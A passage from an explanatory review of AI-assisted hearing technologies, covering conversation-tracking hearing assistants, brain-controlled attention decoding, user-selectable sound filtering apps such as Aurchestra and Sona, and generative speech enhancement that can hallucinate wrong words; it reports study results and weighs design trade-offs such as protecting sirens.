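On artificial two-person conversations, the two models together improved the partner's voice by 12.48 dB, about an 18-fold improvement in the ratio of wanted to unwanted power. A version with only the fast model improved it by 1.45 dB, or about 1.4-fold. Memory accounts for much of the difference. Restricting the slow model to the last 10 seconds reduced the improvement by 2.12 dB, and restricting it to the last second reduced it by 5.74 dB. An ordinary speech enhancer made the partner's voice slightly worse on these conversations, by 1.95 dB on average, because it treats all talkers alike.

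The paper also defines two measures of selection, which it calculates for each turn that a conversation partner takes:

- Accuracy is the share of turns in which the partner's SI-SDR improvement is above zero and higher than that of every interfering talker.
- Confusion rate is the share of turns in which an interfering talker's improvement is above zero and higher than the partner's.

The two figures need not add up to 100%, because in the remaining turns the device makes no voice clearer than it was in the mixture.

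### Conversations among 11 people

To test the assistant on real speech, the researchers recorded 11 people aged 21 to 39 talking freely about subjects such as food and travel. They recorded seven conversations between two people and five among three, each about 10 minutes long. Every talker wore microphones at the ears. A silent participant stood nearby, also wearing microphones, to capture how the conversation sounded to an outsider. The researchers then made 200 test mixtures, each combining a talker's recording of their own conversation with an outsider's recording of a different one. The participants did not use the assistant while they were talking.

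| Wearer's conversation | SI-SDR improvement | Accuracy | Confusion rate | No voice improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 7.84 dB | 85.0% | 1.1% | 13.9% |
| Three people | 6.00 dB | 73.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |

Suppose the woman in the restaurant is with two friends, who speak 100 turns between them. In about 73 of these, the assistant would favor the friend who is speaking. In about 4 it would favor a stranger, and in the other 23 it would improve neither. The low confusion rate therefore leaves out most of the failures. SI-SDR also doesn't measure overall volume, so it can't show whether she would hear her friend faintly in those 23 turns or much the same jumble as before.

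Her experience could also be better or worse than these averages. The assistant improved the partner's speech in about 80% of the test conversations and failed to help overall in the rest.

Accuracy was 98.4% on artificial two-person conversations and 85.0% on real ones. The researchers attribute the further drop with three people to the training data, in which all the three-person conversations were artificial. To make them, the researchers took the timing of real two-person conversations and randomly assigned each turn to one of three voices. Turns in real groups are less random, since one friend may tell a long story while the other only laughs.

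In a separate listening test, 11 people heard conversations with and without processing and rated them from 1 to 5. The average score for ease of understanding rose from 1.97 without processing to 4.35 with it. The listeners rated clips of other people's conversations, with the target already fixed, so the result is better evidence that the sound was good than that the assistant can guess whom the wearer wants to hear. On one question, the highest mark meant that the interfering talkers were "not noticeable", so a device would score higher for making the waiter inaudible, as it would on the noise-awareness scale in the Audéo Sphere test.

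### When turn-taking is a poor guide

The assistant guesses that the wearer wants to hear the people who take turns talking with her. This is often right at a dinner table. The researchers state that they assume the wearer is taking an active part in the conversation, and the failures they report occur when that assumption fails or the timing of turns becomes ambiguous.

In one real recording, the assistant improved the partner's voice by more than 5 dB while the wearer spoke now and then. When she said nothing for more than two minutes, the improvement fell below zero, and it recovered when she spoke again. The cause is fairly clear, since without her voice the assistant has nothing to match the other voices against, but one example can't establish how long a wearer can stay silent before the improvement is lost.

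This is a serious limitation for a wearer who says little, perhaps because she is shy or is enjoying a friend's story. Hearing loss can also make people take less part in conversation. If she goes quiet because she can't follow her friends, the assistant could lose track of them and make them even harder to follow, so she might have to interrupt a friend's story to keep hearing it.

Slower replies are probably a smaller problem. *Hearing-loss related variations in turn-taking time affect how conversations are perceived* (Petersen and Joshi, 2025) summarizes research showing that, in two-person conversations in quiet, people with hearing loss start their turns about 80 ms later than people with normal hearing, and their timing varies by about 180 ms more. Hearing aids removed the average delay and halved the extra variation. *Investigating conversational dynamics in triads* found that in three-person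 conversations, people with hearing loss started their turns earlier than the others, perhaps to avoid losing the chance to speak. The Washington researchers tested much larger changes by randomly shifting the pauses between turns. Shifts with a standard deviation of half a second reduced the improvement only from 6.75 to 6.25 dB, and shifts of 3 seconds reduced it to 4.16 dB.

Coincidences in timing matter more. If a stranger starts speaking just as the wearer's friend does, both seem to be answering the wearer. The improvement averaged 4.98 dB when turns in the two conversations changed within a second of each other, which happened 11.3% of the time, and 8.46 dB when the changes were more than 6 seconds apart. The researchers suggest that future versions could also use the content of the speech. If the wearer asked about the menu, for example, a reply about the menu would fit better than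 a remark about football.

The assistant may also fail to let through a newcomer whom the wearer wants to hear. The researchers tested a talker who left the wearer's conversation for another one, and the assistant correctly began to suppress that voice, but they describe no test of someone joining the conversation. A waiter who asks "Any allergies?" has not yet taken turns with the wearer. If she replied, the exchange would give the assistant some evidence that he belonged in the conversation, but she has to hear the question first. Even for established partners, the improvement averages only 4.77 dB in the first two seconds of a turn, compared with more than 8 dB afterwards, and the waiter would finish his question within those two seconds.

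### Would an override help?

The researchers acknowledge that the assistant may suppress relevant voices. *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations* proposes addressing this with a physical control, such as a button that temporarily turns the assistant off or resets it, but doesn't report a test of one.

The button would help when the wearer can tell that something is wrong, for example if her friend's lips are moving but the voice has faded, or if a story she was following becomes unintelligible. She could then press it and hear the room again. But it would not help with a voice she doesn't know is missing, such as a waiter speaking behind her, and pressing it every minute to check would bring back the noise she was trying to escape.

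The assistant could reduce this problem without waiting for the wearer. It already tracks her speech, so it could gradually let more of the room back in when she has been silent for a while. Li and He similarly recommend that devices steered by brain signals weaken or suspend the steering when the evidence is unreliable. Letting in more of the room would help the silent listener keep her friend's voice, but she would also hear more noise. It would not help with the waiter who arrives during a lively conversation, because the assistant would then have good evidence about the friend and would not let more of the room in. To help her notice him, the device would need to leave outside voices faintly audible or signal that somebody new is speaking nearby.

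Another option is to use the voice of the person the wearer wants to hear as the anchor, instead of the wearer's own. Burke, Raj and Kinahan (2026), in *Target Speaker Identification*, describe a system that stores a sample of one person's voice and recognizes when that person is speaking, so the wearer doesn't need to speak. They tested it on 17 episodes of a radio show, using about a minute of the host's speech as the sample. Recognition took about a second but would not delay the sound, because it ran separately from the audio. The system detected a median of 56% of the host's speaking time at one setting and 68% at a more sensitive one, which also produced more false detections. This approach could suit a student who wants to hear one teacher, but a diner is unlikely to have a sample of the waiter's voice.

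### Reading attention from the brain

Auditory attention decoding uses brain signals to estimate which voice a person is attending to, even when that person isn't speaking. It works because activity in the hearing areas of the brain rises and falls with the loudness of speech, and follows the attended voice more closely than the others.

A common decoder reconstructs the loudness pattern of the attended voice from the brain recording. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula used by Wilroth, Skoglund and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Attentional Challenges Shape the Balance Between Attended and Competing Speech*, is

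x̂(t) = Σ w(n, τ) · y(n, t + τ)

Here y(n, t + τ) is the signal at electrode n a time τ after the sound, and the sum runs over all electrodes and delays of up to 0.6 seconds. Researchers fit the weights, w, to recordings in which they know which voice the person was attending to. The decoder then correlates the reconstructed pattern, x̂, with the loudness of each voice in the room. If the correlation is 0.20 for the friend and 0.05 for the stranger, the decoder picks the friend.

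News reports in May 2026 about brain-controlled hearing aids covered a paper in *Nature Neuroscience* by Vishal Choudhari, Nima Mesgarani and colleagues, "Real-time brain-controlled selective hearing enhances speech perception in multi-talker environments". It describes the system that Li and He discuss, which uses electrodes inside the skull. The four participants all had typical hearing. They were epilepsy patients who already had the electrodes so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures, according to *Brain-Controlled Hearing System Proves Itself in First Human Studies*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

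Each patient heard two conversations at once, one from a loudspeaker on the left and one from the right. The recordings also contained babble and street noise, according to DW's *Hearing aids may cut noise by reading brain signals* (2026). In some trials the researchers told patients which conversation to follow, and in others the patients chose. Every half second, the system examined the last 4 seconds of brain activity, then turned one conversation up and the other down. One patient accused the researchers of secretly adjusting the volume.

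Nature Asia's *Turning up speech volume using brain decoding* (2026) reports that the system identified the attended conversation 72.0% to 90.3% of the time, depending on the experiment, and changed the relative loudness by several decibels. With two conversations, guessing would be right half the time. According to Uyeno's *System Boosts Speech Volume Based on Brain Signals* (2026), all four patients understood more with the system on and preferred it at least 75% of the time. Pupil size, a sign of listening effort, indicated less effort in the two patients researchers measured.

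The researchers also reversed the system so that it turned down the conversation the patient was attending to, which made perception worse. The benefit therefore depended on the direction of the change. Li and He point out that expectation and practice could still have contributed to the results. The study didn't compare brain signals with other evidence of attention, such as gaze, so it can't show that a future hearing aid would need brain signals.

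Forty people with hearing loss also benefited from the adjusted recordings, but the adjustments were based on the patients' brain signals, not the listeners'. Josh McDermott, a hearing researcher at MIT, said in NPR's *A brain-controlled system may help listeners with hearing loss* that the system might be less accurate for people with hearing loss because the signal is weaker.

Few people would accept brain surgery for a better hearing aid, but electroencephalography (EEG) measures brain activity from outside the skull. *Real-time control of a hearing instrument with EEG-based attention decoding*, by Hjortkjær, Wong and colleagues, describes a hearing device controlled this way. EEG signals are weaker and less precise than those from surgically implanted electrodes. In *Neural Tracking of Sustained Attention, Attention Switching, and Natural Conversation*, Wilroth, Keding and colleagues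 (2026) used a mobile EEG cap on 24 people with normal hearing and identified the attended speech 55% to 70% of the time. Electrodes around the ear, which would be easier to build into a hearing aid, showed a weaker relationship between brain activity and the speech.

### Attention is not always intent

Researchers in this field often treat the voice a listener is paying attention to as the one the listener wants to hear. Mesgarani told NPR that the brain signal reveals "the source they want to listen to". *AAD-LLM* (2025), which adds attention decoding to a language model that answers questions about sound, also presents the decoded voice as a guide to the listener's intent. The two voices are usually the same in a laboratory, but at a restaurant table a listener can pay attention to one voice while wanting to hear another.

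| Situation | Turn-taking points to | Attention points to | The wearer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| She listens silently to a friend's long story | Nobody in particular | The friend | The friend |
| A loud argument nearby distracts her from her friend | The friend | The argument | The friend |
| The waiter speaks behind her while she is talking | The friend | The friend | The friend and the waiter |

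The second row is a concern for people who struggle to follow speech in noise. In *A Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Auditory Attention in Multi-Talker Environments*, Haro, Beauchene and colleagues (2025) note that decoders are designed on the assumption that brain signals consistently reflect the listener's focus, but some listeners have trouble keeping track of their intended talker. A hearing aid that amplified whatever captured their attention would make the distraction louder. Haro and colleagues instead used real-time feedback to help listeners attend to that talker.

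The third row matters because people sometimes need to hear what they are not attending to. In a 1959 experiment, some listeners who were following one voice noticed their own name in another. About half of the participants in *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* noticed their name. The same paper cites a study in which only 3% of older adults, with an average age of 72.5, did. Unaided hearing is therefore an unreliable safeguard, particularly at the ages when hearing loss is common. This weakens the argument that a filter removes something the wearer would otherwise have heard. It also supports making a device that does better, for example by deliberately letting her name through.

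Bernhard Seeber of the Technical University of Munich told DW that enhancing one source makes it difficult for the listener to switch to the quieter one, and for the decoder to detect the change. Suppose the friend and the waiter both speak at 65 dB, and the device raises the friend's voice by 5 dB and lowers the waiter's by 5 dB. The wearer then has to notice a voice 10 dB below the one she is following. The patients in the *Nature Neuroscience* study did manage to switch, but when the researchers told them to, the system took an average of 5.1 seconds to follow. In the Washington recordings, an average turn lasted 8.2 seconds, so a new speaker might be more than halfway through a turn before the volume changed.

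Li and He attribute most of the 5.1 seconds to design choices that keep the volume stable. A faster system would react to more passing distractions and decoding errors. If the system turned the other conversation down less, the listener could switch to it more easily but would find the current one harder to understand. Choudhari measured this trade-off in online experiments for a 2026 dissertation, *Brain-Controlled Selective Hearing*, and found that the benefit of such a system also depends on the user's hearing and the difficulty of the scene.

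Wilroth, Skoglund and colleagues, some of whom work at Oticon's research center, describe finding the attended talker and deciding how to treat the others as "separate problems". They analyzed six sets of EEG recordings to see how much the ignored voice still contributed to the brain's response. Instead of reconstructing only the attended voice, their decoder reconstructed a mixture:

attended voice + k × ignored voice

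In many conditions the reconstruction worked best when k was above zero, and the best k generally rose as the sound became harder to follow. In two sets of recordings from hearing aid users, with speech 3 dB above the noise, the reconstruction worked best with the attended voice alone (k = 0). k describes the decoder's performance, and the researchers warn against using it as a volume setting. They have not yet tested which balance of voices best helps a listener understand one talker while staying aware of the others.

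## Headphones that let the wearer choose which sounds to keep

When the wearer chooses which sounds to hear, the device doesn't have to infer her preferences from turn-taking or brain signals. Aurchestra, a prototype from the University of Washington, detects nearby sounds, lists them on her phone and gives each one a volume control. *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing* (Oh, Itani and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an audio engineer mixing tracks in a studio. Two of the four researchers, Itani and Gollakota, also worked on the conversation-tracking assistant.

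*Semantic Hearing* (Veluri, Itani and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's earlier system, which let the wearer pick one of 20 classes of sound to hear, such as birdsong or sirens. Noise-canceling headphones blocked all sound, and a neural network on a phone isolated the chosen class and played it back. A hiker could listen to birdsong this way, but she couldn't also hear her companion.

### What the formula leaves out

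Aurchestra treats the sound reaching the wearer as a sum:

x = Σ sᵢ + n

Each sᵢ is all the sound belonging to one class that the wearer has selected, and n is everything else. The output is

x̂ = Σ vᵢsᵢ

where vᵢ is the volume she sets for that class. A value of 1 leaves the sound as it was, 2 raises it by 6 dB, and 0 silences it.

The second formula has no n, so the system discards everything in n. That includes any sound outside the 20 classes and any sound from a class the wearer hasn't selected. She can select at most five classes at once.

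Suppose the woman is walking to the restaurant with her friend. A siren is approaching from a side street, and a cyclist behind her rings a bell. She has chosen to keep speech, with the volume turned up, and sirens at their normal volume. If the separation were perfect, she would hear her friend's voice amplified and the siren unchanged, but she would not hear the bell.

| Sound | Level in the street | Class | Volume, vᵢ | Level she hears |
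|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend | 65 dB | Speech | 2 | 71 dB |
| Siren | 60 dB | Siren | 1 | 60 dB |
| Traffic | 70 dB | None | None | Nothing |
| Bicycle bell | 68 dB | None | None | Nothing |

The wearer is probably glad not to hear the traffic until she wants to cross the road. But she never chose to block out the bell, and no combination of settings would let her hear it again. In practice, the headphones would let through a little of both sounds.

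The system also averages the left and right channels, so both ears receive the same signal, without the differences that indicate direction. The woman would hear the siren but couldn't tell which side street it was coming from. The earlier system kept the differences between the ears. Veluri and colleagues asked five people to judge the direction of sounds, and the average error was 18° for clean recordings and about 23° for sounds the system had extracted from a mixture.

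### How well it separates sounds

When extracting one sound, Aurchestra improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 11.99 dB (about 16-fold), compared with 7.29 dB (about 5-fold) for the network from Semantic Hearing. Aurchestra's network also has less than half as many parameters.

The 11.99 dB figure comes from a version with one output, which can't give several sounds separate volumes. The version with five outputs can do this, and it improved the SNR by 9.56 dB in the same test. A version with 20 outputs, one for every class, improved it by only 3.51 dB, which is one reason for the limit of five. Results varied a lot from clip to clip, with a standard deviation of about 7 dB for both the one-output and five-output versions. All these figures are for a network designed for a small computer board. A variant for a low-power chip that could fit in a hearing device reached 9.75 dB with one output.

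In a test on real sounds, five people wore the headset in offices, parks and busy streets, and 17 people rated the recordings on 5-point scales. Compared with the unprocessed sound, Aurchestra scored 1.54 points higher for suppressing the background and 0.95 points higher for the overall experience, while the target sounds were about as clear. This comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer Aurchestra to ordinary noise-canceling headphones or to its predecessor. As with the conversation-tracking assistant, removing the sound of a bicycle bell would also have raised the background rating.

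### Which controls appear

A second network detects which of the 20 classes are present and selects the controls to show. Oh and colleagues report that it was 93.2% accurate on five-second clips containing five overlapping sounds. This figure appears to be the share of correct yes-or-no answers across all 20 classes, including the 15 that were absent, rather than the share of sounds it found. A detector that never found anything would score 75% by this measure.

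The detector found just over 89% of the sounds that were present, and just over 82% of the sounds it listed were actually present. In a scene with five sounds, the wearer would lack a control for one of them about half the time, and would see about one control for a sound that wasn't there. A missing control matters more than a false one, because the system discards any sound the wearer doesn't select, and she can't select one that isn't listed.

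Some classes are harder to detect than others. The paper gives each an F1 score, which combines the share of sounds found (R) with the share of detections that were correct (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With five sounds present, alarm clocks scored 0.97, sirens 0.85, car horns 0.82 and door knocks 0.73. The detector tends to confuse short, sharp sounds such as knocks, hammer blows, gunshots and breaking glass.

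Controls also take time to appear. The detector examines five seconds of sound at a time, then needs about 1.6 seconds to process it on an iPhone 17 Pro or 3.3 seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. A sound that starts at the beginning of a five-second segment would get its control about seven or eight seconds later. The app feels faster because it shows results from the previous segment while recording the next one, but this doesn't help with a sound that has just begun. A driver's horn would usually be over before its control appeared. If the wearer had already selected car horns, the separation network could let the sound through almost at once, since it works on 6 ms pieces.

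The researchers tested the app with seven people. Each heard mixtures of three sounds and had to select two of them, either from an alphabetical list of all 20 classes or from a list of detected sounds. The shorter list cut the average selection time by 67.9%, which makes sense because people had fewer irrelevant sounds to scroll past. However, the study timed successful selections from sounds the system already knew, so its results don't show how often the list would lack a sound someone wanted in daily life.

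### Who wrote the list

The wearer can set the volume only for classes of sound that the researchers chose. Veluri and colleagues listed sounds common in places where people might use the system, such as beaches, offices and cafés. From these they chose 20 classes that they thought listeners could tell apart, and Aurchestra uses the same 20. The classes include typing, crickets and toilet flushes, but not traffic, bicycle bells or smoke alarms.

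Both groups also trained their networks to remove sounds from 141 other classes. They took these from AudioSet, a catalog that arranges sounds in a hierarchy, and excluded any class that was a broader or narrower version of one of the 20. A smoke alarm could therefore count as interference, because it is not a type of siren or alarm clock.

In a test on an outside collection, only 180 of 1,445 foreground sounds (12.5%) matched one of Aurchestra's classes. The figure understates Aurchestra's coverage because some mismatches were only differences in labeling, such as when the collection named an individual instrument and Aurchestra's class was "music". Still, many ordinary sounds, such as a dropped coin, had no class.

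A class can also be too broad. All speech shares one control, so at the restaurant the woman can't make her friend louder without making the strangers and the waiter louder too. Combining control over many kinds of sound with control over individual talkers is an open problem, according to Oh and colleagues.

Letting people describe what they want in their own words makes selection easier, but they are still limited to the system's 20 sound classes. Veluri and colleagues tested this with ten people, using ChatGPT to translate each request into one of those classes. Speaking was the fastest and most popular method, and the result matched the researchers' reading of the request 92% of the time. ChatGPT translated some requests for wind or fountains into "ocean", the nearest class available, and turned "The toilet is too loud" into an instruction to keep the sound of flushing.

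### Choosing what to remove instead

The system could also remove the sounds the wearer names and keep everything else. Veluri and colleagues tried this with speech as the target. Listeners rated the result 0.91 points higher when the system isolated door knocks and subtracted them from the recording than when it extracted the speech directly, which sometimes made the voice cut out.

Huang, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sona*, built a phone app around this approach for people with noise sensitivity, for whom sounds such as chewing or a vacuum cleaner can be overwhelming. Sona removes up to three kinds of sound at once and plays

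y = (1 − α)x + αx̂

where x is the original sound, x̂ is the sound after removal, and α is a strength that the wearer sets between 0 and 1. On the way to the restaurant, the woman could choose to reduce traffic with α at 0.75. If the removal worked perfectly, the traffic would drop by 12 dB, from 70 to 58 dB, and her friend, the siren and the bell would all stay at their original levels. Setting α to 0 gives her a bypass.

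Wearers can also add their own classes of sound by recording examples, without retraining the network. Participants in a ten-person study taught the app sounds such as sniffing and a neighbor's dog. Steady or rhythmic sounds worked better than variable ones such as arguing. One participant liked having to teach the app, and said an app that sensed the world and cut it all out "would feel creepy".

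This approach leaves unfamiliar sounds audible by default, which is safer for sounds like the cyclist's bell, but some of those sounds may be ones the wearer can't bear. Removing some sounds can also damage the ones meant to be kept. One participant who was suppressing three sounds could hear that the researcher was talking but couldn't make out the words. Sona's improvement in tests was modest, at about 3 dB, but this figure measures how closely the whole remaining scene matches the original, so it isn't directly comparable with Aurchestra's score for isolated sounds.

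### Should the wearer be able to silence a siren?

Makers could give sirens and alarms a minimum volume setting that the wearer can't override. In Aurchestra's formula, vᵢ could then never fall below some value f for those classes. That value would have to be fairly high, because with f at 0.25, the siren in the street would reach the woman at 48 dB, 23 dB below her friend's voice, and she might well miss it. The system would also need to extract the protected sounds all the time, so sirens, car horns and alarm clocks would take up three of its five outputs.

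The best argument for a floor is that people choose their settings before they know what will happen. Someone who silences sirens at her desk may forget to restore them when she goes out, and she won't hear anything that reminds her. If the control takes seven seconds to appear, she also can't correct the mistake in time. Her mistake can affect other people too, such as the crew of an ambulance she steps in front of. In the Sona study, participants worried about losing emergency cues, and one woman said she wouldn't feel comfortable suppressing sounds while walking down the street.

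Some of the people who most need control over sound find alarms especially hard to bear. Huang and colleagues surveyed 68 people with noise sensitivity, who tended to want voices turned down but alarms removed completely. Some may have been thinking of beeping appliances rather than fire alarms, but a detector could confuse the two. A person may also want to erase car horns when working indoors but not when walking along a busy street, as the University of Washington (2023) points out. A wearer whose headphones won't silence sirens in her bedroom can switch to earplugs, which would also muffle her smoke alarm.

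A floor also depends on how well the system detects and separates sounds. In the test on the outside collection, Aurchestra made sirens about 13 dB worse on average. That average comes from four recordings, too few to say how it would perform in general, but the result is a good reason to test sirens thoroughly before promising to protect them. A wearer who trusts an unreliable floor may take less care in traffic than one who knows she can't hear.

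Samsung's earbuds avoid part of this problem by letting in all the surrounding sound when they detect a siren, so they don't have to separate the siren from other sounds. According to Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy Buds4 Pro Recognizes Sirens and "What Did You Say?"* (2026), the earbuds turn off noise canceling when they recognize a siren above 85 dB, however loud the music is. A quieter siren, such as a distant one, may not trigger the change. Samsung's *Automatic noise adjustments on the Galaxy Buds3 Pro* describes the feature on the previous model as a switch in the app, which is off by default.

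That default probably matters more than whether the floor is permanent. Many of the adolescents who tried Phonak's noise slider hardly used it, and a feature that starts switched off wouldn't protect people who never open the settings. If the protection starts switched on and the wearer can suspend it for a particular place or a few hours, it would cover most people without forcing sirens on someone who can't tolerate them. It would also fit one Sona participant's request for a personal list of "sounds to never cancel", such as a child crying. For a wearer who suspends it, a phone or watch could vibrate when it detects a siren, although a detector that missed the siren would give neither an audible warning nor a vibration.

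## Speech enhancement that regenerates the voice and can change the words

A mask can only turn parts of a recording up or down, so it can't restore a consonant that noise has completely covered. Generative enhancement can fill the gap because it produces new speech, using the noisy recording as a guide. The result may sound as if it were recorded in a quiet room but contain the wrong consonant. If the waiter says "fifteen" over the restaurant noise, the woman could hear a clear "fifty" in what sounds like his voice.

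A generative system learns how likely each possible clean recording is, given the noisy one, and produces a likely clean recording. When the noise is heavy, clean recordings with different words may all be likely.

The listener also loses a cue that a word may be unreliable. When masking leaves noise around a word, she can ask the waiter to repeat it, but generated speech can sound equally clean whether the word is right or wrong.

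### Producing speech step by step

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation*, describe a system called L3-SE that uses a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the noisy recording into two sets of numbers, one about how the speech sounds and one about its content.
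2. The language model uses these numbers to produce tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sound components. Eight tokens describe 80 milliseconds of speech, and each comes from a list of 1,024.
3. A decoder turns the tokens into sound.

The output contains none of the original sound wave. The researchers train the language model by adding noise to clean speech and adjusting the model until it gives a high probability to the clean version's tokens. The model predicts each token from the recording and the tokens it has already produced, so an early mistake can affect later tokens.

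Diffusion and flow-matching systems start from random noise and turn it into speech over several steps. Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AuraSE*, train a flow-matching network on blends of noise, z, and clean speech, x₁. Slightly simplified, the blend at time t is

xₜ = (1 − t)z + t x₁

The network learns to predict the direction from random noise to speech, x₁ − z, using the noisy recording as a guide. To enhance a recording, it starts from fresh random noise at t = 0 and follows its predictions to t = 1 in ten steps.

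Because the starting point is random, two runs on the same recording can produce different words. In *ArtiFree*, Chhaglani, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a diffusion system seven times on a noisy recording of a sentence containing "culpable homicide". A speech recognizer transcribed "culpable" correctly in only one of the seven outputs. Its other transcriptions included "pulpable" and "phelpoval".

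### Why heavy noise favors common speech

Bayes' rule shows how the recording and the system's knowledge of speech combine:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The term p(y | x) measures how well a candidate explains the recording, and p(x) measures how common it is in ordinary speech. Suppose "fifty" is twice as common as "fifteen" in sentences like the waiter's. In a quiet room, the recording might fit "fifteen" 100 times better, so the odds are 50 to 1 in favor of "fifteen," the correct word. In a loud room, noise covers the end of the word, so the recording might fit "fifteen" only 1.2 times better. The odds in favor of "fifteen" then drop to 0.6 to 1, and the system would produce "fifty" in about five runs out of eight.

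Real systems learn patterns of sound and don't necessarily compare whole words, but the same shift occurs. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (Shetu, Habets and Brendel, 2026) tested generative systems at different noise levels. With speech 4 to 7 dB below the noise, a small speech recognizer got 89% of words wrong in the untreated recordings and between 39% and 62% wrong after enhancement, so the systems had recovered a lot of speech. When speech was more than about 7 dB below the noise, however, errors rose sharply and the outputs contained sounds that were not in the original speech.

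### Wrong words and wrong voices

*PASE*, a 2026 conference paper by Rong, Hu and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A linguistic hallucination changes the content, for example from "fifteen" to "fifty". An acoustic hallucination changes the speaker's characteristics, so the waiter gives the right price in somebody else's voice. The woman might notice if a friend's voice changed, but she is less likely to notice a plausible wrong number.

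Their system, PASE, starts from WavLM, a model that other researchers trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech from the surrounding sound. WavLM learned from this which sounds tend to occur together. Rong and colleagues make two copies of WavLM. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes clean speech. They train the other, the student, to produce the same output from a noisy version of that speech.

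A vocoder, a network that produces sound waves, then generates speech from two layers of the student. The last layer mainly carries the phonetic content, and the first carries details of the voice. Adding the first layer raised speaker similarity from 0.57 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, but it also let some noise through, and predicted sound quality fell from 3.42 to 3.09 out of 5.

Knowledge of typical speech can lead a system to invent words, but it can also help the system interpret a noisy recording. The student model's word error rate was 7.6% when it built on WavLM's earlier training and 38.6% when the researchers trained it from scratch.

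The team compared PASE with other systems on 1,000 artificially noisy recordings. UTMOS, a neural network, predicted how listeners would rate the naturalness of each output on a scale from 1 to 5. The team calculated the WER from a speech recognizer's transcripts.

| System | Predicted quality | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated recording | 1.44 | 0.77 | 14.4% |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 2.62 | 0.80 | 9.9% |
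| StoRM (diffusion) | 2.55 | 0.63 | 45.9% |
| FlowSE (flow matching) | 1.74 | 0.57 | 30.1% |
| LLaSE-G1 (language model) | 3.17 | 0.42 | 36.6% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 (commercial) | 4.09 | 0.60 | 21.3% |
| PASE | 3.09 | 0.80 | 7.5% |
| Clean original | 3.26 | 1.00 | 2.6% |

Adobe's tool had the highest predicted quality, above even the clean originals, but the speech recognizer made about 50% more word errors on its output than on the untreated recordings. The three competing generative tools also increased word errors.

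Some of the gap may come from training data. The researchers trained TF-GridNet themselves but used released versions of the other competing models. They later noted that the released version of FlowSE was trained on a small dataset. When they retrained FlowSE for a follow-up study, it still had a WER of 27.8% on a different set of recordings, compared with 14.7% for the untreated sound.

### Better sound in StuPASE

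PASE's output still sounded poor in rooms with strong echoes. Rong, Gao and colleagues had trained it to reproduce speech with some simulated early echoes, so in *StuPASE* (2026) they retrained it to reproduce speech without them. They then replaced the original vocoder with a flow-matching network and a simpler vocoder.

On 1,000 new recordings, many with strong echoes, the new system improved both the predicted quality and the word errors.

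| System | Predicted quality | Speaker similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated recording | 1.42 | 0.54 | 14.7% |
| TF-GridNet | 2.22 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 3.85 | 0.49 | 26.0% |
| SenSE (flow matching) | 3.88 | 0.68 | 12.7% |
| PASE | 2.44 | 0.53 | 14.0% |
| StuPASE | 4.08 | 0.68 | 11.6% |

PASE barely improved on the untreated sound in this test, while StuPASE removed about a fifth of the word errors. Enhancement can therefore improve the sound without making the words less accurate, but better sound doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a separate test on echoing speech, the researchers removed the cleaned phonetic information that guides StuPASE. The predicted quality was still 3.25, twice PASE's 1.61, but the error rate rose from 7.9% to 36.4%. Replacing the retrained vocoder with the new generator also lowered speaker similarity from 0.80 to 0.74.

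Human listeners also preferred StuPASE, rating its sound quality an average of 4.19 out of 5 on 70 difficult recordings, compared with 3.59 for SenSE. They did not hear the clean originals, so they could not detect a wrong word if it sounded natural.

Developers decide how to balance these goals. Shen and colleagues trained AuraSE with a combined score that gave 40% of the weight to sound quality and 20% each to word errors, speaker similarity and content similarity. A diner with a nut allergy might give the words more weight. AuraSE also uses a transcript that a speech recognizer makes from the noisy recording. A correct transcript helps, but if the recognizer wrongly writes "fifty", the transcript could steer the voice toward the same mistake. The network keeps a separate path for the recorded sound to limit this risk.

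### What quality scores miss

UTMOS and DNSMOS, another widely used predictor, score only the finished output, so they can detect hiss or a robotic voice but cannot compare the words with what the talker said. In the noisier of two tests by Wang and colleagues, a generative system called UniSE scored 4.01 on UTMOS, higher than the clean originals at 3.47. A speech recognizer got 33.6% of the words wrong in UniSE's output, compared with 12.0% in the untreated recordings.

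Such scores can be high even when there are no words at all. *Are These Even Words?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2025) tested two quality predictors on fluent gibberish generated by a model, and neither distinguished it from real talks. The paper also tested measures of how well a language model could predict the speech. Some separated gibberish from real speech, but they would be little help in checking the waiter's price, because "fifty" is as plausible as "fifteen".

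Training a speech enhancer to score well on a quality predictor can encourage errors that the predictor doesn't penalize. In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (2024), enhancers trained this way added a speech-like sound to the short silence at the start of recordings. The sound became stronger as the predictor's score counted for more in training, and the predictors seemed to give higher scores when it was present.

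Comparing the output with a clean original can expose changes in content, but many such measures also penalize harmless differences, such as a generated voice saying the same thing with slightly different timing. *LL-SDR* (2026), which describes a token-based enhancer, leaves out PESQ and similar measures for this reason. In *Evaluation Metrics for Generative Speech Enhancement Methods*, however, Pirklbauer, Sach and colleagues (2023) recommend PESQ for heavy noise and consider DNSMOS suitable for moderate or light noise.

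The most direct test is to ask people what they heard. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe clean, noisy and enhanced recordings. The speech ranged from 2.5 dB below the noise to 10 dB above it. Participants got 85.6% of words right in the untreated noise, 81.2% after enhancement by a non-generative system, and 69.0% after enhancement by SGMSE+, a diffusion system. Yet SGMSE+ had the highest score from a predictor that used only the output.

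The study shows that people can understand fewer words after enhancement even when the predicted quality improves. It doesn't show that enhancement always has this effect, especially in heavier noise or for people with hearing loss. All five enhancers were trained on one fairly small dataset, and none was PASE or StuPASE. The listeners could also pause and replay the recordings, which the woman at the restaurant can't do.

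### Counting changed phonemes

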